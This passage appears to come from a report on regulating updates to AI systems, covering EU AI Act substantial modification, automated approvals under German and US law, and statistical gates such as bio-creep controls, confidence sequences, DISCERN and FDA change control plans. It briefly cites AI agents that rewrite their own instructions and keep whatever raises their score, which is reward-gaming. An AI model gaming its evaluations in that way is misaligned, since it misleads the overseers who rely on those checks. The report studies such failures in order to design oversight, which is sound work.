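AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, can also change without a new release, for example by accumulating memories. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their providers cannot trace such changes. The paper treats the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as unsettled and found no guidance on it from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026.

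Schnurr wants routine updates to remain exempt so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The research series that includes Schnurr's paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, although the views are Schnurr's own. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This could catch the kind of gradual decline that AEGIS allowed in its brain tumour model when the researchers loosened the tolerance.

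### Guidance, dates and medical devices

The European Commission must by law issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page. It planned to develop them during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives consultation deadlines for guidelines on transparency and high-risk requirements, but not for those on substantial modification.

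Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical software does. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, offers another model, based on whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An automated gate could apply a list of permitted changes fairly easily, but deciding whether an update creates new risks would often require a person.

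*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left Articles 3(23) and 43(4) unchanged. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", which the amendments do not define. Updating an old system could therefore bring it under the full rules, which gives its developer a reason not to update it. An old system would also probably lack an initial assessment under the Act, and so have no approved plan for future changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change.

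Makers of medical devices follow the assessment procedure in device law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. But Khan and Saeed point out that device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". It deals with changes mainly through the maker's quality management system and oversight by a notified body. An update that the AI Act exempts may therefore still need a notified body's approval under device law. US law is clearer for device makers because Congress has expressly authorised predetermined change control plans.

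By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product laws already give equal protection. Article 43 is not among the duties it may limit, so device makers will probably still have to classify each update under both the AI Act and the product law that covers their devices.

### Fully automated decisions in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met. German tax offices already issue automated assessments under a separate tax law, which allows them unless there is a reason for an official to look at the return. Taxpayers can create such a reason by explaining their circumstances in a free-text field.

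A product approval could meet the section 35a conditions if the authority had to grant it whenever test results reached fixed thresholds. An approval that required an official to weigh benefits against risks would be much harder to automate. The same is true of a suspension under rules like those in Article 44 of the AI Act, because choosing whether to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate requires discretion. However, section 35a may not govern certificates issued by notified bodies, because it applies to public authorities and notified bodies are often private companies.

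A legislature could remove the authority's discretion by enacting a rule that approval lapses when, for example, a model's sensitivity falls below 0.65. The authority then could not make an exception, even for a hospital that had no alternative to the model.

German law relaxes some of the usual safeguards when a decision is automated. The authority may skip the hearing that normally comes before an adverse decision, and sometimes it need not state its reasons. It must still consider relevant facts that the person or company concerned raises and that the automated procedure would miss. So a developer that blamed a poor result on a faulty hospital scanner would need a way to tell the authority.

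### Automated decisions in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of section 35a. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that federal agencies could let machine-learning systems make some decisions without human involvement and still comply with existing constitutional and administrative law. Officials would have to define the system's goal and be able to justify its use.

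US courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency fails to connect the evidence to the result, but this requirement need not rule out mechanical decisions. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld tables that the government used to decide whether people claiming disability benefits could do other work. The tables gave an answer based on a person's physical ability, age, education and work experience. The government had adopted them through public rulemaking, and claimants could still argue at a hearing that the tables did not fit their case.

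An automated gate with published thresholds resembles those tables, as long as the software applies the published rules. AEGIS approved iteration 8 of its sepsis model although its written rules required clinical review. If a regulator's gate did the same, a court would have good grounds to overturn the approval. A gate that uses a language model as the judge would be even harder to defend, because the regulator might not be able to explain why one update passed and a similar one failed.

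The US Constitution also requires fair procedure (due process) before the government takes away someone's property, which can include an existing licence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. Measured error rates for a gate would therefore be useful as both legal and technical evidence.

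Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring AI developers to get government approval before releasing models. They expect few due process problems but advise lawmakers to specify when a developer acquires an entitlement. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a system, and that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Automating approval would speed up individual decisions, but it alone would not speed up the rulemaking needed to set or revise the approval thresholds.

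Delegating the decision to a private company raises a separate problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecoms subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, partly because the government agency keeps the final say. Coglianese and Lehr see less danger in relying on software, since an algorithm has no financial interests. But that argument is weaker if the developer writes the tests or supplies the results. If a regulator approved every update that passed a developer's gate, the developer would in practice be making the decision, even though the regulator formally kept the final say.

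### Does suspension need stronger safeguards than approval?

Both US and EU law give a company more protection when an authority acts against it. In the United States, an agency must usually give written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends a licence. In the EU, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that a system under its direct supervision breaks the Act. The company can respond and see the case file, except for some confidential information. If the AI Office finds no grounds for such a decision, it closes the case with immediate effect.

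There are practical reasons for this difference. A company may have invested heavily in an approved product, and hospitals may have reorganised their work around it. A flu season or a faulty data connection could trigger an automatic suspension that removes the product from every hospital at once. Refusing an update usually does less damage because the previous version stays in service, although refusal can still do harm if the update fixes a serious fault.

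The argument for strict safeguards on approval is that patients are not parties to the procedure. A company whose product is wrongly suspended will complain immediately, and an official can restore the approval. Patients harmed by a wrongly approved update may never learn that the software missed their cancer, so the errors can continue for a long time, and restoring the old version does not undo the harm.

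Automatic suspension needs stronger safeguards for a company's right to object, including a quick route to a human decision. But automatic approval cannot tolerate more error than suspension can. Few people are in a position to appeal against a wrong approval, so automatic approval needs better evidence of accuracy before it begins and independent checks on approved updates afterwards.

The law leaves room for a short automatic pause before that decision. US agencies can skip advance notice when public health or safety requires immediate action. In urgent cases, EU market surveillance rules let authorities act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. A legislature could use these exceptions as a model for a pause that expires unless an official confirms it within a few days. Permanent withdrawal is much harder to justify without a hearing.

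### How regulators already use AI

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for staff across the agency. The FDA said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code for databases and help choose sites for inspection. One FDA official said generative AI had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes during an earlier pilot. This is one user's account of certain tasks and doesn't measure how much faster the agency reaches decisions.

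Elsa does not approve products, and reviewers still judge whether a study is sound and whether a product's benefits justify its risks. In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa's output had included nonexistent studies and misrepresentations of real research. They also said it lacked access to many of the documents they needed, including companies' submissions. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could generate false information, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said staff did not have to use it.

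These reports show that Elsa made errors, but not how often or whether any affected an approval. An invented study is fairly easy to catch, because a reviewer who looks for it will find nothing. If a summary leaves out a serious side effect, the reviewer may have to read the original documents to notice, which takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Frequent updates would make this worse, since reviewers would have more summaries to check and less time for each.

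## What statistics can guarantee over a series of updates

An automated gate runs a hypothesis test on each update. The test starts from the assumption (the null hypothesis) that the update is unacceptable, for example because it is more than 2 percentage points less accurate than the version it would replace. The gate approves the update only if the update's test results would be unlikely under that assumption. At the usual 5% level, an unacceptable update has at most a 5% chance of passing. A gate can also block a good update by mistake. Its power is the probability that it approves a good update.

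The Moscow mammography centre instead compared measured scores with fixed limits and made no allowance for chance. If a developer had claimed a sensitivity of 0.84, the limit 10% below that would be about 0.76, so a new version would have to flag at least 38 of the 50 abnormal mammograms. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.70, which misses almost twice as many abnormal images as a version that met the claim, would still flag 38 or more about 22% of the time. The centre's limit on the AUC might stop some of these versions, but it relies on the same 100 images.

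A gate can also test the wrong assumption. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares a gate that approves an update unless it detects harm with one that approves only when the evidence rules out a loss beyond the tolerance (a non-inferiority test). In the paper's example, an update lowers a score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The first gate approves this update 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. The first gate also gives developers a reason to run small, noisy tests, because such tests make approval easier.

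Checking more groups of cases, such as languages or types of patient, makes the harm-detecting gate even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that slightly exceeded the tolerance in one of 32 groups. The harm-detecting gate approved it in 99.7% of trials, partly because correcting for 32 tests raised the evidence of harm required in each group. The non-inferiority gate, which required every group to pass, approved it in 2.6%.

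### How errors add up

A well-designed test will still let bad updates through if developers use it often enough. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the formula. If every update is unacceptable and each has an independent chance η of passing, the chance that at least one of G updates passes is

1 − (1 − η)^G

With η = 5% and G = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, the same figure as for the 20 failed repairs in Marino and Lane's design. With 100 updates it is over 99%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every update is unacceptable, but most developers try to improve their products. If only two of the 20 updates were unacceptable, the chance that at least one passed would be about 10%.

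A regulator can limit the total by dividing the 5% among all the updates in the series. With 20 planned updates, each could be tested at the 0.25% level. When the number of updates is unknown, Sun and colleagues give update number r a share of 6/(π²r²), because these shares add up to 1 over an endless series. With a total of 5%, the first update is tested at about the 3% level and the tenth at only 0.03%. Later updates therefore need stronger evidence, but the number of test cases required grows only with the logarithm of r.

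### Bio-creep and the choice of reference

Performance can decline over a series of updates even if the gate never makes a statistical error. If the rule allows each update to score up to 2 points below the previous version, ten approved updates can lose 20 points in total. If the gate instead compares each update with the originally approved version, the total loss cannot exceed 2 points.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen in drug trials when researchers show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep by simulating six policies for approving software updates. Four of the policies tested each update and accepted it if it was better on sensitivity, specificity or both, and no more than 5 points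 worse on either. These four differed in what they compared the update with.

| Policy | Rule | Final sensitivity, declining updates | Final sensitivity, updates that rise and fall | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Approve no updates | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Blind | Approve every update | Not shown | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
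| Baseline | Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements earn back some of the budget | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. The simulated developer alternated which one got worse. Reset approved about nine of these updates, each of which looked like a reasonable trade against the previous version, and together they lowered both measures by roughly 7 points.

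Baseline prevented most of that loss, but it did badly when the updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. It ended at 0.749, about 5 points below BAC, because a version much worse than the one in use could still beat the original. A fixed reference therefore guarantees a minimum but does not protect later gains. Reset did well in this simulation because a version that had declined on both measures could not show an improvement on either.

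BAC protects both the minimum and the gains by requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. It allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. These limits also slow down good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was about 2 points lower under BAC than under Reset.

A simpler rule would compare each update with the original version and with the best version approved so far. Comparing updates with the last approved version instead of the best one would let small losses build up again, as they did in the brain tumour trial of AEGIS once the researchers loosened the tolerance.

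Feng and colleagues also tested BAC on data that changed over time, so that a worse model sometimes looked better for a while. Average sensitivity under BAC was 0.687 in this test, compared with 0.712 for a product that never changed. They concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good updates. They suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automated policy handle the updates in between.

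### Using the same test data again

Labelled test cases are expensive, so a developer may want to test every update on the same ones. But each verdict reveals something about those cases, so a developer who keeps changing the model until it passes may fit the model to the test.

Testing many candidates on the same data causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tried 100 slightly harmful candidates on one set of test data. A gate that didn't correct for the number of candidates released a harmful one in 97.5% of simulation runs. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. *PACE* (2026) describes the same mistake in AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep every change that seems to raise their score.

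Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how often apparent improvements are false by running thousands of simulated update decisions on collections of real and synthetic datasets. A simple rule accepted any update that improved the validation score, and Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on separate data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates, depending on the collection, brought no improvement or made the model worse. The share was 38–64% among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above 2 points. Sunaryono's own acceptance rule never scores a candidate on the cases used to pick it, and it requires a minimum gain after allowing for chance. It reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%.

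In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at the FDA, simulated a developer who deliberately exploited the test used to approve updates. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and submitted 50 changes for testing on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed. With no correction for reusing the cases, the test approved at least one inferior update in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test indicated an AUC gain of at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by an average of 0.025.

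The standard correction divides the error budget equally among all the tests that could occur. Because a developer can react to each verdict, 15 yes-or-no verdicts allow for 32,767 possible tests, so each gets almost none of the budget and is very hard to pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead pass the unused budget from a successful test to later ones. Their best method also asks the developer to describe in advance how it expects to produce updates, and reserves less of the budget for other paths. In simulations with mostly good updates, this method approved 5.5 updates, compared with about two under the standard correction, and both kept the chance of any bad approval at 10% or less. A detailed change plan therefore has statistical as well as legal value, because it lets a regulator approve more good updates from the same test data.

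Sun and colleagues avoid reusing test data by generating new data after the developer has finalised each version. They tried this on an AI agent that decides whether a generic drug delivers its active substance like the original. The agent was allowed to wrongly declare drugs equivalent at most 5% of the time. In each of 20 runs, a language model proposed ten updates to the agent. Without any check, every run deployed a version above the 5% limit. With a fixed benchmark, 20% of runs did. With fresh data, none did, and the procedure still kept 82% of the power that the best valid updates could have achieved.

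This works because statisticians can simulate a drug study in which they know the right answer. They cannot simulate new mammograms or conversations with the same confidence, so most regulators would need a supply of real cases that the developer has never seen.

### Evidence that stays valid however often one looks

A test can end without a clear answer, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses three outcomes: accept, reject and inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the old version stays in place, and the developer may collect more data only under a plan made in advance or with a method designed for checking the results repeatedly. Otherwise the developer could keep adding cases until the update passed by chance.

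Confidence sequences are such a method. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it every day has many chances to be wrong. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series continues, as Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it. In symbols, where θ is the true value and C_t is the interval after t cases:

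- Ordinary interval: for each t, P(θ is in C_t) ≥ 95%.
- Confidence sequence: P(θ is in C_t for every t) ≥ 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the only difference is that "for every t" moves inside the probability. An analyst can therefore stop at any time, even if the results so far prompted the decision. But the intervals are wider, so reaching a clear result usually takes more cases than it would in a single test of a planned size.

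Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor a model after release. "Risk" here means the model's average loss, such as its error rate. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases before release and calculate an upper bound for it.
2. Add a tolerance for the amount of deterioration that users can accept.
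3. After release, update a lower bound on the error rate as correct answers arrive.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If performance never deteriorates beyond the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, even if the monitoring runs for years. In one simulation, 1,000 cases before release gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. A model with a measured error rate of 10% would then trigger an alarm only once the evidence indicated that its error rate was above 17.5%. This margin keeps false alarms rare, but it means the method may miss a real deterioration of 6 or 7 points.

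The method responds to errors and ignores harmless changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a model that reads handwritten digits. Shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although people would find this the least troublesome of the distortions tried. A detector that uses only the inputs, like the one in AEGIS, cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one.

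When conditions keep changing, the guarantee applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the model above handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 30%. The average passes 17.5% only after another 6,000 cases. Starting a new test at regular intervals detects such jumps sooner but makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, and the regulator can control only how often they occur.

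### DISCERN: labelling only the disagreements

Labels are often the most expensive part of testing an update, because an expert has to supply the correct answer for each case. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a method that reduces this cost by comparing the old and new versions' answers on the same inputs. When both versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree can make one more accurate than the other.

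The method uses four quantities:

- **Δ** is the average loss of the new version minus that of the old one. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, Δ is the fall in accuracy.
- **ρ** is the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree.
- **B** is the largest loss that a single answer can cause. With the 0-or-1 scoring above, B = 1.
- **ε** is the largest loss of performance that the operator will tolerate.

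Since each disagreement can change the loss by at most B, it follows that

|Δ| ≤ Bρ

If two versions disagree on 0.3% of inputs, the new one can be at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate. If the tolerated drop is 1 point, the update passes without anyone labeling cases. DISCERN estimates the disagreement rate ρ with a confidence sequence and approves the update once the upper bound on Bρ is below the tolerance ε, where B is the most the loss can increase on a single input.

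When the versions disagree too often for that, DISCERN asks experts to label a random sample of the disagreements. The saving depends on ρ. Suppose ρ = 10% and ε = 1%. An expert who labels ordinary cases at random needs a number of labels of the order of

ρ/ε² = 0.10/0.0001 = 1,000

Only one in ten of those cases is a disagreement, and the rest say nothing about Δ. Labelling only disagreements requires a number of the order of

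ρ²/ε² = 0.01/0.0001 = 100

These orders of magnitude leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so a real audit could need several times as many. Balachandran proves that no method with the same guarantee can improve on these orders. The ratio between the two is 1/ρ, so the saving is greatest when an update changes few answers.

Balachandran tested DISCERN by replaying data through 785 pairs of old and new models. At a tolerance of 1%, 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates finished without any labels. The 163 audits in which the two models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The number of labels in these replays grew in proportion to ρ, not ρ², because the tests were not large enough for the squared term to dominate.

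DISCERN also raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of the 660 audits where the new model was at least 2 points worse, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. One of the harmful updates simplified the model to make it cheaper to run. An engineer might consider that change routine, but it typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

The 56% figure depends on the mix of updates. In most pairs, Balachandran retrained or compressed only the model's final layer, and the typical benign update changed fewer than one answer in a thousand. After fine-tuning, some fully trained language models gave different answers from their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs. A developer that regularly replaces its whole model should expect to pay for labels much more often.

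DISCERN compares each update with the version in use, so small losses can still accumulate over many updates (bio-creep). Balachandran divides an error budget over the whole series, which limits the chance that any certificate is ever false. But even if every certificate is true, a tolerance of 1% allows each update to lose almost 1 point, so ten updates could lose almost 10. The operator could prevent this by also comparing every update with the original version. That would mean keeping the original running, and labeling would become more expensive as later versions disagreed with the original more often.

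### Where the guarantees stop

DISCERN's guarantee does not cover open-ended text. The inequality requires that identical answers receive identical scores, and it is useful only if the two versions often give identical answers. Two versions of a chatbot rarely produce the same paragraph, so ρ would be close to 100% and the limit on Δ would be too loose to be useful. Balachandran extends the method to numerical outputs, such as a predicted probability, but not to text whose quality a person or another model has to judge. The language models in the study only sorted text into categories.

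Confidence sequences can still help an auditor who searches for a chatbot's failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time, and applies it to a language model that extracts social information from medical notes. The result depends on a reliable way to recognise a failure.

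Inputs also change over time. Balachandran tested DISCERN on artificial data that changed gradually or in sudden bursts. DISCERN's 95% confidence sequence should have excluded the true average in at most 5% of tests, but it did so in 6.4% of the gradual tests and 15.9% of the sudden ones. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases largely fixed the problem, although the error rate for sudden bursts was still 6.5%.

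For some products, the correct answers, or labels, arrive too late to be useful. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose maker checks its predictions against diagnoses made within 30 months. If the maker updated the software monthly, it would release about 30 versions before it had complete results for the first. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of research that uses model predictions to get more information from a small number of labels. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner.

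Users react to the model as well. Doctors who come to trust it may stop checking its answers, and those who lose trust may ignore correct warnings. The model can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the records will then show a false alarm. A very useful model could therefore look inaccurate, and an approval gate might let a worse one replace it.

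*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows for such reactions. Its method adjusts how readily it approves updates as results arrive, and the model can decline to answer, for example by passing a case to a doctor. If the loss from declining is known, the average loss over the whole period stays below that amount plus a margin. But the method must be given the correct answers at every step, and there must be a limit on how fast conditions can change. A good average can also include a very bad month, and the method cannot repair misleading records like those in the sepsis example.

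### Rare harms and the rule of three

Some harms are so serious that a regulator would accept them only if they were extremely rare. Suppose each use of a product independently causes such a harm with probability p. The chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million uses with no harm. If one harm occurs, it takes about 4.7 million uses in total.

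The Moscow centre's technical monitoring covered 593,261 mammograms. Even with no failures, this would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 200,000. The centre's experts checked the findings on only 1,160 mammograms, and finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about one in 390.

The rule also requires someone to notice every failure. A popular chatbot might reach 3 million uses in a day, but its developer may never learn that a user followed dangerous advice. The recorded uses must also resemble future ones. Three million ordinary conversations provide little evidence about what happens when someone deliberately tries to misuse the model.

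Each update restarts the count of failure-free uses unless the old evidence still applies. A developer releasing a new version every month would need about 100,000 failure-free uses a day to reach 3 million before the next release. DISCERN's inequality could partly solve this for products that give simple answers. If the old and new versions gave identical answers on 3 million inputs, their disagreement rate would be below one in a million with 95% confidence, with no labeling needed. If the old version also had 3 million failure-free uses, the new version's failure rate would be below two in a million with at least 90% confidence, since both bounds have to hold. A newly retrained model is unlikely to match its predecessor that closely.

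### Which criteria a proof can serve

A statistical proof can support a criterion that scores each case, with a tolerance and a method of choosing cases set in advance. A mathematical proof about software can cover every possible input, but only for properties of the code itself.

| Criterion | What a proof can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity stays within 2 points of the original version | A limit on the chance of any wrong approval in the series | That future patients will resemble the test patients |
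| Accuracy does not fall in any of ten named patient groups | The same limit, if every group has enough cases | That no other group is worse off |
| A payment server blocks every refund above a limit | That the code blocks them, whatever the AI model writes | That the limit is sensible |
| A chatbot gives sound medical advice | How often a particular judge would approve its answers | That the judge is right |
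| Fewer than one death occurs per million uses | An upper limit on the death rate, given millions of well-recorded uses | That the records include every death |
| Extra cancers found justify extra false alarms | Nothing | The whole judgement, which depends on values |

The second criterion can require a lot of labelled data. With the most general method that Zhang and colleagues describe, an update that shows no change needs about 15,000 labelled cases in each group to pass at a tolerance of 2 points. More specialised tests need fewer, but small groups may still never have enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on images of digits, the gate kept the old model every time because there were too few data to certify a new one.

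A proof about code could also show that the gate's software applies its written rules in every case. Trying to prove this would have exposed the missing clinical review in AEGIS's sepsis trial.

All the statistical proofs assume that the cases and labels are genuine. Suppose a sepsis model catches 252 of 360 patients, a sensitivity of 70%. If the developer quietly removes 20 of the patients it missed, the sensitivity rises to 74%, and a confidence sequence calculated from the remaining 340 would show the improvement as if it were real.

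## Medical devices: the record of pre-approved changes

American makers of medical devices can already release some updates after checking them against criteria that the FDA approved in advance as part of a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the practice a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all devices, not only those that use AI.

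### What a plan contains

The maker submits its plan along with the application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each change the maker intends to make, and how well the changed device must perform.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
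- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The description of modifications could list retraining on images from that scanner and require a sensitivity of at least 90% on them. The protocol would specify how many test scans the company needs, where they come from, who labels them and which statistical test applies. The impact assessment might list the risk that retraining makes the software worse on images from older scanners, so the protocol would need a test on those too.

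A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, so it doesn't include small corrections. It can't include very large changes either. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give general permission to let a device learn by itself, add new intended uses or replace the model without restriction. For example, the stroke software could not start looking for tumours under its plan.

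### The maker judges its own update

In a webinar on the policy, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained what a maker does when an update is ready. The maker first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether it followed the plan's methods and the update met the performance requirements. If all three conditions are met, the maker records its reasoning in its own quality system and releases the update without FDA review of the new version.

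If either answer is no, the ordinary rules for modified devices apply, and in most cases the maker must file a new application. Changing the plan generally also requires a new application. Otherwise, a maker whose update failed could lower the threshold.

The FDA therefore approves the criteria, and the maker collects the evidence, judges it and in effect makes the decision. An FDA inspector can read the maker's records later, but by then patients may have been using the update for months. Section 515C also lets the FDA require a maker to report when a device does not work as intended under its plan, but the maker can report only the problems it notices.

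One rule limits how far standards can slip. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If the older product has changed under a pre-approved plan, the maker must compare its new product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. This prevents a form of bio-creep, in which small losses permitted in one company's product become the standard for its competitors.

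### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices in FDA databases that were authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. The researchers also checked what the public could learn about each plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

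| Element of the plan | Share of plans reporting it publicly |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The public documents for about 12 of the 43 devices therefore lacked some of the information the FDA recommends disclosing. The FDA may well have seen the missing information, but hospitals also need it to decide whether to retest a product after an update. Among the plans that explained how users would hear about changes, 70% relied on revised labelling or instructions, and only 30% mentioned writing to users directly. A radiologist who does not reread the instructions might never learn that the software had changed.

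Dabek and colleagues call the low number of plans a missed opportunity and conclude that the barriers remain unidentified. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main barrier, since makers with differing levels of experience obtained plans. Timing partly explains the low number. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, so for most of the period makers had at best a draft to work from.

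The plans may also suit only a narrow range of changes. A change has to be big enough to need a new application and predictable enough for the maker to specify its tests before the first version goes on sale. A company that expects to rebuild its model around some future technique can't describe the change in advance. It may prefer to get the product approved first and deal with updates later, and if it then wants a plan, it generally has to file another application. Some makers may not intend to update at all, which would fit the low update rate that González and colleagues cite.

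The 43 plans also don't include the number of updates makers have released under them, or how many of those updates made a device worse. Makers keep that information in their own files, so after about six years of plans there is still no public error rate for this way of approving updates.

### Fibresolve: one update in detail

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans and helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find it hard to tell IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and some patients need surgery to remove a tissue sample. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these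 is missing, the software uses version 1.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the 300 patients from the trial that supported the original authorisation. The patient counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans, which show more detail, and 137 of the patients had them.

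| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF not flagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans: patients with IPF flagged, out of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice scans: patients without IPF not flagged, out of 97 | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The researchers report a p-value of 1.00 from a different test on the same disagreements, but that test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged (63 for both) rather than how often each was right.

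The plan required only that version 2 not be much worse than version 1, with a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. Measured sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so version 2 passed and would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm on these patients.

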